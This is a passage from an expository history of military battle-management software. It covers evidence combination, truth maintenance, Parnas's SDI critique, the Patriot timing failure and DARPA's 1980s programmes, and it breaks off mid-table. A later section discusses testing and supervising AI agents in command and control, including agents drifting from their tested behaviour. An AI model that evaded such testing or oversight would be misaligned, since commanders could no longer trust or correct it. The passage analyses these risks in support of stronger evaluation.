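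Even when the result looks sensible, it may not show that the sensors disagreed. If both sensors had divided their support equally between "bomber" and "airliner", Dempster's rule with 10% doubt would give each about 0.49, almost the same as the 0.47 from the two contradictory sensors. The rule discards more support when the sensors contradict each other, 81% compared with about 40% when they are undecided. The Belgian researcher Philippe Smets proposed leaving out the final division. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) describes this as allowing for an "open world", in which the truth may not be among the listed possibilities.

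Designers can at least display the discarded share to the commander as a warning. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* asks what to do if someone then rejects the result but still has to make an important decision. One useful step on a carrier would be to check whether the sensors are tracking two different aircraft. If they are, both reports could be correct, and no formula for combining them would give the right answer.

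### Keeping track of assumptions

Jon Doyle at MIT dealt with contradictions through a truth maintenance system, which stores a justification with every conclusion and updates the conclusions when a justification fails. He published it in full in 1979. An earlier summary, *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving*, presents the system as part of an effort to let programs reason about their own reasoning.

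Each justification has two lists. The program accepts a conclusion if it accepts everything on the "in" list and nothing on the "out" list. For the conclusion "the aircraft ignored our query", the in list might contain "no reply received" and the out list "our interrogator is broken". If a technician reports a fault, the program withdraws the conclusion, and then withdraws "hostile" if nothing else supports it. An ordinary rule base would leave the 0.8 in working memory unless somebody had written a rule to remove it.

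When two beliefs contradict each other, Doyle's system traces both back to the assumptions behind them and drops one of them. Cohen considered the choice of which to drop highly arbitrary. De Kleer, the Xerox researcher who had worked on common-sense physics, objected that the system can hold only one consistent picture at a time, so it cannot compare two plausible ones. A commander with contradictory reports may need to make that comparison.

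De Kleer had run into this problem with a program that found faults in electronic circuits. The program assumed that every component worked, predicted the voltages and compared them with measurements. A contradiction meant that at least one component in a particular group had failed. To choose the next measurement, the program had to keep several incompatible explanations available.

Johan de Kleer's 1986 system labels each conclusion with the smallest sets of assumptions that support it. On a carrier, the conclusion that an aircraft is hostile might depend on the assumptions that the radar track is accurate and the interrogator works. The conclusion that it is an airliner might depend on the assumption that an escort identified the right aircraft. These three assumptions cannot all be true, so the program records them as an impossible combination. It keeps both conclusions and discards only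 what depends on all three assumptions. An officer can see which assumptions conflict and might start by testing the interrogator.

The number of combinations doubles with each doubtful report. If each of thirty reports may be either trusted or not, there are 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. But if three of the reports cannot all be true, the program can rule out the 134 million combinations that contain all three without examining each one. De Kleer wrote that his system was practical even with 1,000 assumptions, because it rarely had to consider more than a tiny fraction of the combinations.

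Deciding what to show the commander may be the harder problem. Fifteen aircraft with two contradictory reports on each allow 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations of one report per aircraft. The staff can often consider each aircraft separately, but they have to consider all fifteen together to decide whether the aircraft are making a coordinated attack. Truth maintenance does not estimate which combination of reports is most likely.

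Cohen proposed combining truth maintenance with Shafer's theory. When reports conflict seriously enough, his system looks for an assumption that strongly affects the result but has little evidence behind it, and revises it. This resembles what a good intelligence officer does more than averaging the reports would. But Cohen was still exploring how to use the system on aerial photographs and gave no test results. The system can revise only assumptions that somebody has recorded.

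By the mid-1980s, researchers had several reasonable ways to handle honest sources that sometimes disagree, so the critics' claim that AI could not cope with uncertainty was too broad.

### When an enemy makes the sources agree

An enemy can also deceive a fleet without producing contradictory reports. In 1944 the Allies wanted Germany to expect the main invasion near Calais rather than in Normandy. They used double agents, false radio traffic and dummy landing craft, all of which pointed to an army that did not exist. German intelligence officers took these sources to confirm each other, so people can make this mistake too.

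Suppose the carrier's program uses three signs that an aircraft is civil: it follows a published route, flies at an airliner's speed and height, and transmits a civil transponder code. Suppose also that every civil aircraft shows all three signs, and that each sign appears on 40% of hostile aircraft. Each sign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 and counts 0.6 against "hostile". The combined score for "hostile" is -0.936.

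The program's calculation implies that only about 6 of 100 hostile aircraft will show all three signs, because 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064. But if the enemy disguises 40 aircraft completely and the other 60 not at all, 40 attackers will pass all three checks. Engineers who test the signs one at a time will find nothing wrong, because each sign still appears on 40% of hostile aircraft.

Dempster's rule has the same flaw. If each sign gives 0.6 to "not hostile" and 0.4 to "don't know", the combined support for "not hostile" is also 0.936. Discounting each sign by 10% lowers this only to 0.90, because the rule treats the doubts as independent too. In *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (1986), Zadeh and Ralescu describe statistical independence of the sources, which deception violates, as the only essential restriction the theory then placed on the rule.

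The designer of a Bayesian network can avoid assuming that errors are independent by linking all three signs to a node for "disguised", but has to guess the probability of a disguise, just as they have to guess that of radar silence. Truth maintenance doesn't require independent errors either, because it does not count reports. But nothing in it triggers a check of the three signs while they agree.

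The disguise can even outweigh a true report. Suppose a submarine sees the aircraft leave an enemy airfield, and its report has a factor of 0.8 for "hostile". A program that counts the three signs separately gets (0.8 - 0.936) / (1 - 0.8) = -0.68, so it gives no alarm. If it counted them as one disguise, with a single factor of -0.6, the result would be 0.5 and Rule 3 would alert the commander.

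## Why battle-management software is hard to test before a war

Trials could expose errors like these before a battle, but David Parnas thought nobody could stage the right trials for missile defence. Parnas was a professor of computer science at the University of Victoria in British Columbia and had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft. In 1985 he sat on a panel that advised SDI on computing for battle management. His fee was $1,000 a day, according to *"Star Wars" Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002), a guide to teaching the dispute. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and enclosed eight short essays with his letter. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) contains them in full. He had no general objection to weapons work, and he left the politics of SDI to others.

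### Unknown requirements, no trial and no repairs

Software that aims at a missile contains assumptions about how the missile moves, how often to sample the sensors and how to filter out noise. Engineers usually know what a program has to do, but SDI's engineers would have to guess the properties of Soviet warheads and decoys. The Soviet Union could change some of those properties on the day of the attack. The engineers also could not predict which of their own satellites and communication links would still be working.

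Programmers can usually try out military software before a war. Parnas wrote that even a minor change to an aircraft's software requires extensive ground tests, then flight tests that come close to battle conditions, and that bugs still appear in combat. Nobody could stage a Soviet missile attack to test missile-defense software in the same way.

Once software is in use, users find the remaining faults and programmers fix them. Parnas described programmers travelling to Navy ships by helicopter, and debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam. He believed that software became reliable only through such repairs. A Soviet missile would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, which left no time for such repairs during an attack.

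Bridge builders need fewer tests than programmers because small changes in load have small effects. A bridge that holds 20 tonnes will also hold 15, but a program that correctly tracks 10 missiles and 20 missiles may fail at 15 because a faulty branch in the code affects only that case. Parnas considered this a permanent difference between software and older kinds of engineering.

Parnas had seen fault-tolerant systems work only where experience showed which failures were likely, failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. None of these conditions would hold in a nuclear attack that also targeted the defence's satellites.

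Bowyer notes that Parnas did not base his argument on the size of the program, although much of the public debate was about size. An official study in 1983 estimated about 10 million lines of code, and Adams, in *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, reports later estimates of more than 40 million. Even a much shorter program would have had to deal with unknown decoys.

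The argument applies less to DARPA's carrier system, because a fleet can exercise against its own aircraft every year and programmers can repair the software between battles, as they did in Parnas's helicopter example. Enemy tactics would still be partly unknown, though. DARPA also hoped to reuse much of the carrier software for missile defence, and good results in fleet exercises would have been poor evidence that it would work there.

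### A new rule for every failure

Parnas had a separate objection to expert systems. He distinguished two meanings of "artificial intelligence". The first is any work on problems that only people could solve before. He had seen outstanding work of this kind, but it used ordinary scientific methods and offered nothing special for SDI. The second is heuristic or rule-based programming, the method behind expert systems, and he called this method dangerous.

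He wrote that the rules people give turn out to be inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate. When the program fails on some case, its developers add a rule for that case, and after enough additions nobody can predict its behaviour. In his words, "One never knows when the program will fail." Adding rules this way also makes the program harder to test. Testers who understand how a program is organised can choose a few cases to stand for many, but if each rule is a patch for one incident, a successful test may show only that the patch works for that incident.

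Parnas gave little evidence. He wrote that the AI programs he had studied closely worked in a few obvious cases and failed in general, but he did not name them. The only example he named was Digital Equipment's XCON, which he had read was a "maintenance nightmare". He believed that conventional software could do XCON's job better, but he did not build any. XCON's high accuracy suggests that trial and error can produce a useful program where customers report mistakes every week, but SDI would have no such customers. It would also lack experts to question if Parnas was right to doubt that anyone could look at objects in flight and reliably tell warheads from decoys.

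For *Applications of Artificial Intelligence to the Strategic Defense Initiative*, Air Force captain Gozzo (1985) interviewed people in several Defense Department organisations, who were more hopeful about AI. They rated expert systems among the most useful techniques for SDI's battle management, and expected AI to help classify events, allocate weapons and even make the system easier to test. Gozzo warned that these were opinions and perceptions. They do not answer Parnas's explanation of why adding rules makes testing harder.

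### Proofs and the rising moon

Mathematical proof is a potential alternative to trials because it can cover every possible input. In 1985, every program Parnas had seen proved correct was well under 500 lines long. In 2009, researchers in Australia proved that seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code, conforms to its specification.

Parnas also objected to proofs, regardless of length, because a proof compares a program with a specification, and SDI had no specification that anyone could trust. Brian Cantwell Smith, who had helped write the 1984 assessment, extended the point to all programs in *The Limits of Correctness in Computers* (1985). He argued that every program works on a model of the world, which has to leave most of the world out. Because the specification uses the same model, a "proof of correctness" can show that the program agrees with the specification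 but not that the model fits the world.

For example, a mathematician could prove that the program alerts the commander in exactly the cases that the carrier's three rules specify. The program would still raise the alarm over an airliner with a transponder knocked out by lightning.

Smith's example was the false alarm caused by radar echoes from the rising moon. Thompson describes it in *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*. On 5 October 1960 the warning station at Thule in Greenland reported that missiles were on their way to the United States. The Canadian air marshal in command at the central defence room had the report checked, and after 15 to 20 minutes the staff knew it was false.

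Thompson also gives the everyday example of a billing program that subtracts the units a customer has paid for from the units used and sends a bill for the rest. This works until a customer who has used nothing new gets a bill for £0.00. The company apologises and changes the program. Thompson argues that automatic control becomes reckless when the situations are too varied to list in advance and the first serious mistake leaves no chance to correct the second.

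Thompson concludes from this that reliable automatic systems for launching missiles on warning are impossible, "not ever". The argument doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because an incomplete specification makes failure possible but not necessarily likely. That possibility still matters. Engineers could learn about the moon from one false alarm because people decided whether to launch the missiles.

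### A defence in many small parts

The panel continued without Parnas, and the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concluded that industry could develop the necessary computers and software "within the next several years". But the panel accepted much of his case, writing that there could never be a full-scale test short of a war, that all software of useful complexity contains errors, and that neither expert systems nor proofs would be sufficient in themselves. It also rejected the contractors' designs because the contractors had chosen sensors and weapons first and left the software to be added later, at less than 5 percent of the cost.

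Danny Cohen, the panel's chairman, and Charles Seitz, a computer designer on the panel, defended its conclusion in a 1985 debate at MIT sponsored by Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist, spoke against them. According to Bowyer in *Video Review*, Weizenbaum mainly argued that it is impossible to write software for a system whose specifications nobody can know in advance.

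Seitz replied that the system's overall design mattered more than the programming technique. The contractors had imagined a network that tracked every object and coordinated every shot. The panel preferred small groups of satellites that could detect and attack missiles on their own. Some groups would waste shots on missiles that others had already targeted. The panel's preliminary estimate was that this defence would need about 20 percent more shots in the first minutes of an attack than a perfectly coordinated one, or 1,200 instead of 1,000.

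Engineers could test one group and infer how the whole system would perform. The Eastport Study Group compared this with testing nuclear missiles. If 16 of 20 missiles hit their targets in tests, planners can assume a similar proportion will do so in war, because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's.

The inference depends on the groups failing independently. Richard Lipton, a Princeton computer scientist on the panel, took the idea further in a debate at Stanford on 19 December 1985. According to an attendee's account in the Arms-Discussion Digest (1985), an electronic newsletter, Lipton proposed having no central battle management at all. Every platform would have its own sensors, weapons and software, from different suppliers. He said one could even come from the KGB. Parnas answered that the platforms would still form a system, because the problem was so hard that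 they would have to share information. He added that nobody had shown that the successive layers of the defence would fail independently.

The number of warheads that get through a layered defence depends heavily on whether the layers fail independently. The moderator at Stanford put the Soviet arsenal at about 9,000 warheads. As a hypothetical example, suppose the defence has three layers and each stops 90% of the warheads that reach it. If the layers fail independently, 9,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 9 warheads get through. But if the 10% that escape the first layer carry a disguise that also defeats the other two, 900 get through. Testing each layer separately would show a 90% interception rate in both cases.

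Using software from different suppliers reduces the risk of shared failures but does not remove it. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decided, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor. They ran a million test cases on each version. Most versions were very reliable, but different versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have by chance, because some inputs are harder for everyone.

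Decentralising was still good advice, because it makes the software simpler, limits the damage from an error in one group, and allows realistic trials of the parts. But it doesn't help against a decoy that nobody foresaw, because every group would meet the same decoy.

### Simulated battles and the telephone network

SDI's defenders relied on simulation for everything that a small trial could not cover. The Eastport Study Group wrote that simulation could "largely (but not completely)" replace traditional testing if done with unprecedented thoroughness. It wanted several simulators, built by different teams and checked by independent experts. It also proposed sending simulated data to satellites already in orbit, so that engineers could test the real equipment against a simulated attack.

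John McCarthy (1985) argued in a letter of 31 July that programmers could prove parts of the software correct and create simulated battles "more stressing than a real attack". He wrote that scientists who called reliable SDI software impossible were speaking beyond their competence.

Thompson objects that a simulation repeats the assumptions of the specification it is supposed to test. This objection is too strong if a separate team writes the simulation, because that team may account for something the first team forgot, such as the moon. Simulation is also very good at revealing failures that occur when a computer is overloaded, which are common. Adams describes a military communication network that performed well in routine use but slowed badly when more regional centres joined it during an exercise. But if neither team knows about a problem, running more simulated battles will not reveal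 it.

Parnas had asked what would happen if the Pentagon was wrong about an enemy's weapons, and later work on missile defence ran into this problem. Bowyer recounts how Nira Schwartz alleged that the contractor TRW had exaggerated its software's ability to tell warheads from decoys. One review team found that the programs were "well designed and work properly", provided that the Pentagon was right about which warheads and decoys an enemy would use.

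McCarthy's other evidence was the telephone network. AT&T's switching program had 50 million lines of code and 14,000 interconnections, against an estimated 4,500 for SDI, and he wrote that it had worked from the moment the company turned it on. Solomon Buchsbaum, a vice president at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, made a similar argument at a Senate hearing on 3 December 1985. *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (Gordon, 1985) reported his statement that the network as a whole was more reliable than its components. Parnas answered that people used the telephone system constantly and that no enemy was trying to make it fail.

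The telephone network does show that very large programs can work, but it also showed how similar parts can fail together. On 15 January 1990, a mistake in newly updated software made AT&T's long-distance switches disrupt each other as they recovered from a minor fault. All 114 switches ran the same code, and the network was crippled for about nine hours. Engineers then found the mistake and removed it. Parnas had said that SDI would allow no time for this kind of repair.

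### How much defence is enough

The two sides also disagreed about what SDI had to achieve. President Reagan had asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and Parnas took that goal literally. Adams reports that Cohen would have counted any progress towards it as a major accomplishment. The Eastport Study Group thought early versions only had to stop enough warheads to make Soviet planners doubt that an attack would succeed, and did not expect them to be nearly perfect.

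The lower standard answers critics who demanded perfect software, but only partly answers Parnas, who objected that nobody would know how well the defence worked. If its success rate could be anywhere from 0 to 90%, a cautious Soviet planner would have to allow for 90%, so the uncertainty helps to deter an attack. But a cautious American president would have to allow for 0%, and so could not give up the nuclear missiles that SDI was supposed to make unnecessary. At Stanford, Parnas added that the Soviet Union would respond as if the defence worked, for instance with more weapons, so the United States would face the consequences of having a shield it could not trust.

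Bowyer thinks Parnas won the MIT debate. In his deliberately simplified summary, Parnas said "We can't test it" and Seitz replied "We can build it." This is a little unfair to Seitz, since ease of testing was one of the panel's main reasons for dividing the system up. Bowyer also reports that students who accept Parnas's argument often think a defence against a handful of missiles from a small country would be feasible, although its engineers would not know the enemy's decoys either. His explanation is that designers can add enough spare capacity against a small attack for the system to survive some failures. If so, the force of Parnas's argument depends on how large and how clever the attack is.

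### The Patriot's clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery covered the area but did not fire. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), traced the failure to a timing error.

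After the radar first detects a missile, the Patriot's computer predicts where the missile will appear next and looks only in that area, called the range gate. The prediction uses the missile's speed and the time. The computer counted time in tenths of a second from the moment the crew switched it on, and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is an endless fraction, just as one third is in decimals, and the computer kept only 24 bits of it. This lost about 0.000000095 seconds in every tenth of a second. There are 3.6 million tenths of a second in 100 hours, so the error came to:

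3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels a long way in a third of a second. GAO's figures show how the range gate drifted:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.03 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 687 |

GAO estimated that a Patriot would lose track of an incoming Scud after about 20 hours of continuous running. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. The Army had designed the Patriot mainly to shoot down aircraft in Europe, where crews would move it often and run it for only a few hours at a time.

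On 11 February, Israel told the Army that the gate shifted noticeably after eight hours. Programmers had a correction ready by 16 February, and on 21 February the Army warned crews about "very long run times" but did not specify how long was too long. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Until then, crews could have reset the error to zero by restarting the computer.

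The failure fits Parnas's account in that the Army used the software in conditions its designers had not expected, and a real war exposed the fault. But engineers could have found the fault in a trial by leaving a Patriot running for four days and testing it against simulated Scuds. They had no reason to think of that trial while everyone assumed that crews would switch the system off. A proof of correctness could have missed the fault for the same reason, if the specification had covered only short runs.

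### Testing software agents for command

In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, which uses AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. DARPA had wanted the carrier system to do something very similar. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" in its announcement. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined whether existing methods can support such promises in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*.

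A review of 240 documented testing practices identified eight assumptions behind them, all of which are weaker for software agents. The assumptions fall into four groups: that testers can specify what a system will do and encounter, that the system stays the same between testing and use, that tests of its parts reveal how the whole will behave, and that people can supervise it.

An AI agent chooses which sources to consult, uses software tools and may remember earlier sessions. If it does remember them, then after a week with one headquarters it may behave differently than it did in testing, even if no one has changed its code. Its errors can also accumulate. If each step in a task is right 99% of the time and one uncorrected error spoils the result, a 50-step task succeeds 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% of the time. Real agents correct some of their mistakes and build on others, so testers have to examine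 the whole sequence of steps.

Richard and colleagues see the weakness in the inference from test results to behaviour in the field. An agent can pass every required test without giving a commander good reason to rely on it in a real operation. Parnas had made much the same criticism of a system with a very different internal design.

They propose making narrower claims. The available evidence does not support a broad claim that an agent is safe for command and control. It could support a claim that the agent works within a defined mission, that software blocks certain actions, and that its answers vary by no more than a measured amount from run to run, although some of the methods needed are still immature. The evidence would have an expiry date, and a named person or office would be responsible for whatever remained uncertain. Like the Eastport panel, they want designers to restrict a system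 until people can test it. They did not assess whether operators can supervise such agents, which is a large gap because the defenders of battle-management AI in the 1980s relied heavily on supervision by a commander.

The Pentagon's usual scale for judging new equipment, technology readiness levels, runs from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a system proven in operation. Browne and Bailey (2025) point out in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that an AI model could reach level 7, a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They propose five further checks: whether the system pursues its commanders' aims, whether test evidence justifies confidence in it, whether an organisation oversees it after delivery, whether its data suit the mission, and whether its users are ready.

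These checks are sensible, but someone still has to decide what counts as passing. Browne and Bailey accept that complete confidence is impossible. They also accept that a 5% error rate may be tolerable in software that gives advice but intolerable in software that controls a weapon. They expect some systems to need thousands of simulated missions. Simple statistics supports that figure, because testers need about 3,000 consecutive missions without a failure to be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 missions. Even then, the result applies only if the missions resemble those the system will face in war.

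### Parnas's conditions for software that changes in days

The shortage of time to fix software during a war is the problem that has eased the most since 1985. Developers can now update or retrain a model in days and send it over a network, whereas the corrected Patriot software took ten days to reach Dhahran after it was ready. This speed is a great advantage in a long war but makes no difference during a half-hour missile attack.

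Fast repairs also introduce new faults. Adams cites estimates that a programmer who removes one error has a 5 to 50 percent chance of introducing another. Even at 5 percent, ten independent fixes have a 40 percent chance of adding at least one error. Those estimates concern conventional programs of the 1980s. Retraining a neural network can have less predictable side effects, because it may change behaviour that nobody meant to change.

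The requirements for battle-management software are still partly unknown, even when the system learns from examples. Developers of such a system do not have to write down what a decoy looks like, which removes much of the labour of building a rule base. But the examples come from the past or from a simulation, and an enemy can prepare something that appears in neither.

How realistically battle-management software can be tested before a war depends on its job. Every working day, staff officers can try out software that sorts reports or plans deliveries, and they will notice many of its mistakes. But no one can rehearse a large nuclear attack, or the first hours of a war with an enemy who has kept new methods secret.

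Parnas's objection to heuristic programs applies more strongly to neural networks, because their developers also improve them by trial and error but cannot read the resulting rules. Neural networks can handle far more situations than XCON could, which makes them more useful but also gives testers more to cover.

Strictly, testers also have to restart their count of 3,000 clean missions after each update. Automation makes this practical. If a simulated mission takes ten minutes, 100 computers can run all 3,000 in five hours. But the series would still contain only the enemy tactics that somebody had thought to simulate.

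## What the battle-management programmes delivered

The Strategic Computing Program cost $1,000,417,775.68 between 1983 and 1993, according to accounts that the historian Alex Roland obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Roland and Philip Shiman trace the spending project by project in their history of the program. By the mid-1980s DARPA had split its battle-management proposal into systems for the Pacific Fleet's headquarters, an aircraft carrier and the Army, while the Air Force worked on the pilot's associate. Military officers tried all of these systems, so the systems' record is good early evidence on whether the critics were right.

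### Five programs for Pearl Harbor

DARPA planned five cooperating expert systems for the fleet headquarters in Hawaii. Roland and Shiman describe their tasks and their progress:

| Program | Task | Progress by late 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| FRESH | Monitor the readiness of the fleet's ships and help assign them | In routine use |
| CASES | Compare the strength of American and hostile forces | Begun in August, nearly a year late |
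| CAMPSIM | Simulate the outcome of different courses of action | Not begun |
| OPGEN | Draw up operation plans for a chosen strategy | Not begun |
| STRATUS | Help develop strategy for the whole theatre | Not begun |

The developers worked in a room near the operational headquarters. Their computers received the same data as the headquarters, but a fault in them could not disturb real operations. Experienced officers tried each version and told the developers what to change. This was close to the gradual method that the Defense Science Board's task force had recommended in 1984.

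The first version of FRESH arrived in June 1986. Officers could question it in ordinary English through a language program called IRUS, which recognised about 5,000 words, including naval terms and proper names. By 1987 FRESH was doing in 90 minutes what usually took the staff 15 hours.

That tenfold gain came on a task with unusually good data. FRESH dealt with the Navy's own ships, whose crews want headquarters to know their condition. A captain may overstate a ship's readiness, and a report may be late, but the staff can ask the ship. A related research program, PROTEUS, extracted information from the fleet's written reports of equipment failures. Its first version handled reports about air compressors, which suggests how narrow a subject had to be for software to process reports about it reliably.

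CAMPSIM, OPGEN and STRATUS were much closer to what DARPA had advertised in 1983, but none of the five programs was meant to infer an enemy's intentions or improve its own rules after each phase of the fighting. DARPA had promised both capabilities for the carrier system, but they were dropped from the fleet project before anyone had tested them.

Roland and Shiman judge battle management a success because it left the Navy with two useful expert systems for planning and analysis. They do not name the two, but by their count at least three of the five programs for Pearl Harbor never became working tools. They suspect that budget trouble delayed CASES, and it may have held back the others too. The failure of those three programs is therefore weak evidence that software could not do the work.

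### Two systems on the *Carl Vinson*

The carrier system, called the Combat Action Team, was supposed to watch for threats to a carrier group and recommend responses. It included an expert system that raised alerts and a tool that questioned officers to obtain new rules. The Navy installed it on the *Carl Vinson* in early 1986. According to Roland and Shiman, fleet exercises that May convinced the Navy that the system was useful, and an improved version went on a six-month tour of the western Pacific. But it could not keep up with events in real time, which was a serious defect because it was meant to warn of attacks.

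Secrecy made the system harder to improve. Its developers at Carnegie Mellon University had no security clearances, and many did not want them, so they had to guess what the ship's data looked like and invent substitutes. Twice a year they sent a new version to a Navy laboratory, which added the real knowledge, then removed all the secret material before sending the program back. As a result, the developers, who were best able to notice gaps in the rules, never saw the rules applied to real reports.

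In the early 1980s, officers of the *Carl Vinson* and Carnegie Mellon had already installed ZOG, a network of workstations for managing the ship's work, and an expert system that advised on launching and landing aircraft. In 1984, General Cushman cited the ship's computer system as a success. Sloane (1991), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence by the United States Navy*, called the effort a failure because the crew rejected it.

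Sloane gives two reasons for the failure. The Navy had asked the ship's own people, rather than its research organisations, to develop the software, which conflicted with the routines and duties of a working carrier. The technology was also unsuited to the ship's tasks, at least in the experienced officers' view. Neither reason has much to do with missing or contradictory reports. Even a perfectly reliable program could have failed in the same way if nobody on board had time to maintain it.

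The officers may have doubted the programs because of real limits in them, so the case does not completely clear the technology. But it may be weak evidence about expert systems in particular. Roland and Shiman repeat a story that Allen Newell, the AI pioneer behind ZOG, was once asked how much AI it contained and answered "none".

### AirLand Battle Management

The Army named its project after AirLand Battle, the doctrine for fighting a war in Europe. The project's main planning program, FORCES, combined three expert systems, which planned a corps' movements, a division's movements, and a corps' artillery support. Another program, TEMPLAR, was to help NATO plan air missions over central Europe, and a tool called STARS would let developers build more expert systems for the Army.

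Small AI groups at Fort Leavenworth, Fort Sill and other bases collected the knowledge from the Army's own specialists, and soldiers tried the prototypes as soon as they were ready. One prototype, ANALYST, went to the 9th Infantry Division and received enthusiastic reviews.

DARPA aimed to cut the time a corps staff needed for a battle plan from three days to two hours. The 90-minute figure for FRESH, by contrast, described work the program was already doing. Officers' good reviews of a program in peacetime cannot show that its plans would have worked against an enemy.

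The Army paid part of AirLand's cost from the beginning and was due to take over the whole project by 1990. The budget cuts that ended DARPA's autonomous land vehicle largely spared AirLand, partly because the Army wanted it so much. By then the war it was meant to plan was becoming unlikely, and its rules for stopping a Soviet advance through West Germany would have needed extensive rewriting for a war anywhere else.

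### The Pilot's Associate

The Air Force's cockpit assistant used five cooperating expert systems. According to *Pilot's Associate* (Banks and Lizza, 1991), one assessed the situation outside the aircraft, one assessed the aircraft's condition, one planned the mission as a whole, one planned immediate tactics, and one communicated with the pilot.

In February 1986 DARPA gave contracts of $13.2 million to a team led by Lockheed and $8.8 million to one led by McDonnell Aircraft. Both companies paid half the costs themselves because they hoped the experience would help them win the contract for the Air Force's next fighter.

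In March 1988 Lockheed demonstrated its system in a simulated cockpit. According to the Good Science Project, the program diagnosed a stuck fuel valve, replanned the mission when circumstances changed, advised the pilot on how to evade an attack and released flares. It took 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight. McDonnell's demonstration went badly.

A demonstration in November 1989 ran some of the expert systems on faster machines and in faster programming languages. It also included reasoning from imperfect sensor data, which the critics had said AI programs could not do. But because designers choose the imperfections in a demonstration, it did not establish that the program could cope with those of real combat.

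The Good Science Project puts the point when the Pilot's Associate had clearly failed at around 1991, while Roland and Shiman date its final demonstration to June 1992. Officially it was an "unqualified success", but Carl Lizza, the Air Force officer who had managed the project, considered it a failure. He wrote that the behaviour of the cockpit displays was "anything but intelligent or intuitive". No such system had entered service by the end of the decade.

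Computing speed was a temporary obstacle. The program was six times too slow in 1988, but computers of the period roughly doubled in speed every eighteen months to two years, a rate that would close the gap in four or five years. The planners had counted on such progress and also expected help from the parallel computers that DARPA was paying for.

A shortage of money is harder to blame, because Lockheed succeeded in 1988 despite deep cuts to Strategic Computing in 1986.

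A change in the customer's demands did more damage. In 1986 a presidential commission urged DARPA to build more prototypes of usable equipment. Soon after the 1988 demonstration, according to Roland and Shiman, DARPA told the Air Force to stop experimenting and build something that could run on available computers in an existing aircraft. The Good Science Project instead attributes the decision to the Air Force, which was pleased with the demonstration. Lizza complained that the project lost its freedom to "explore, create, postulate, and fail". Under pressure to deliver, and worried about speed, the engineers replaced the system's flexible design with a more conservative one.

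The unsolved technical problems would probably have caused trouble anyway. The expert systems pursued separate goals and sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice. Lockheed addressed this with a "plan and goal graph", which helped the program identify the pilot's goals and fit its advice to them. The program was less successful at interpreting other aircraft, and could not recognise certain manoeuvres or predict accurately where they would lead.

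In a passage quoted by the Good Science Project, Banks and Lizza list methods for reasoning under uncertainty among the areas that "lacked sufficient research", along with models of the pilot, development tools, and ways to verify and validate such systems. The project ended when it did because of the new orders, but these gaps help explain why the finished product was disappointing.

### DART and the Gulf War

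The programme's best-known success was a logistics tool, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART). It helped planners schedule the movement of a huge US army to Saudi Arabia after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. DART could handle up to 50,000 vehicles, people and items of cargo at a time, and produced in hours plans that had previously taken weeks. Planners could correct the data, run the schedule again and see where it failed.

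Roland and Shiman repeat the claim that DART contributed enough to the war to justify everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI. They give no calculation, and a good one would be hard to produce, since nobody knows how the deployment would have gone without DART. Planners used it in a real emergency, which is better evidence of its value.

DART mostly supports the critics, because it worked in the kind of narrow, well-understood domain where they expected such programs to work. A tank has a known weight, a ship has a known capacity, and the distance from Germany to the Gulf does not depend on anyone's intentions. The records contain plenty of mistakes, such as the wrong number of trucks for a unit, but these are accidental and can be corrected with a telephone call.

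Iraq also made the task easier by not attacking the transport. If submarines had been sinking the ships, the planners would have had to guess which cargoes would arrive, and the enemy would have tried to make those guesses wrong. Transport planning against a stronger navy would be much more like battle management.

DART is evidence against the view that AI had no place in serious military planning, but Ornstein, Smith and Suchman had not made so strong a claim.

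### CADET against human planners

The Army and DARPA later returned to battle-planning tools. In the late 1990s the Army began funding CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, and DARPA adopted it for one of its programmes. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd et al., 2016) explains how it works.

A commander first sketches a plan on a map and adds a short statement, which together contain 2 to 20 main tasks, such as an attack along a certain route. For a division, which has about 12,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 weapons, a staff of three or four typically needs two to eight hours to work out the details. CADET takes about 20 seconds on a laptop to expand the sketch into up to 500 actions, with routes, timings, supplies and expected losses.

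CADET accounts for the enemy in a loop, looking for a likely enemy reaction to each friendly action and then for a friendly response. But the user supplies the central idea of the plan and the initial estimate of what the enemy will do, so people still do the part of the work that the critics considered hardest for a machine.

CADET's developers tested it around 2002 with five scenarios. They prepared twenty packages, ten from CADET and ten from human staffs, and restyled half of each group so that their appearance did not make their origin obvious. Nine judges, mostly serving colonels and lieutenant colonels, each graded four packages without knowing which were CADET's. A grade of 5 out of 10 meant typical quality for current Army work.

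| Packages compared | CADET | Human staffs |
|---|---|---|
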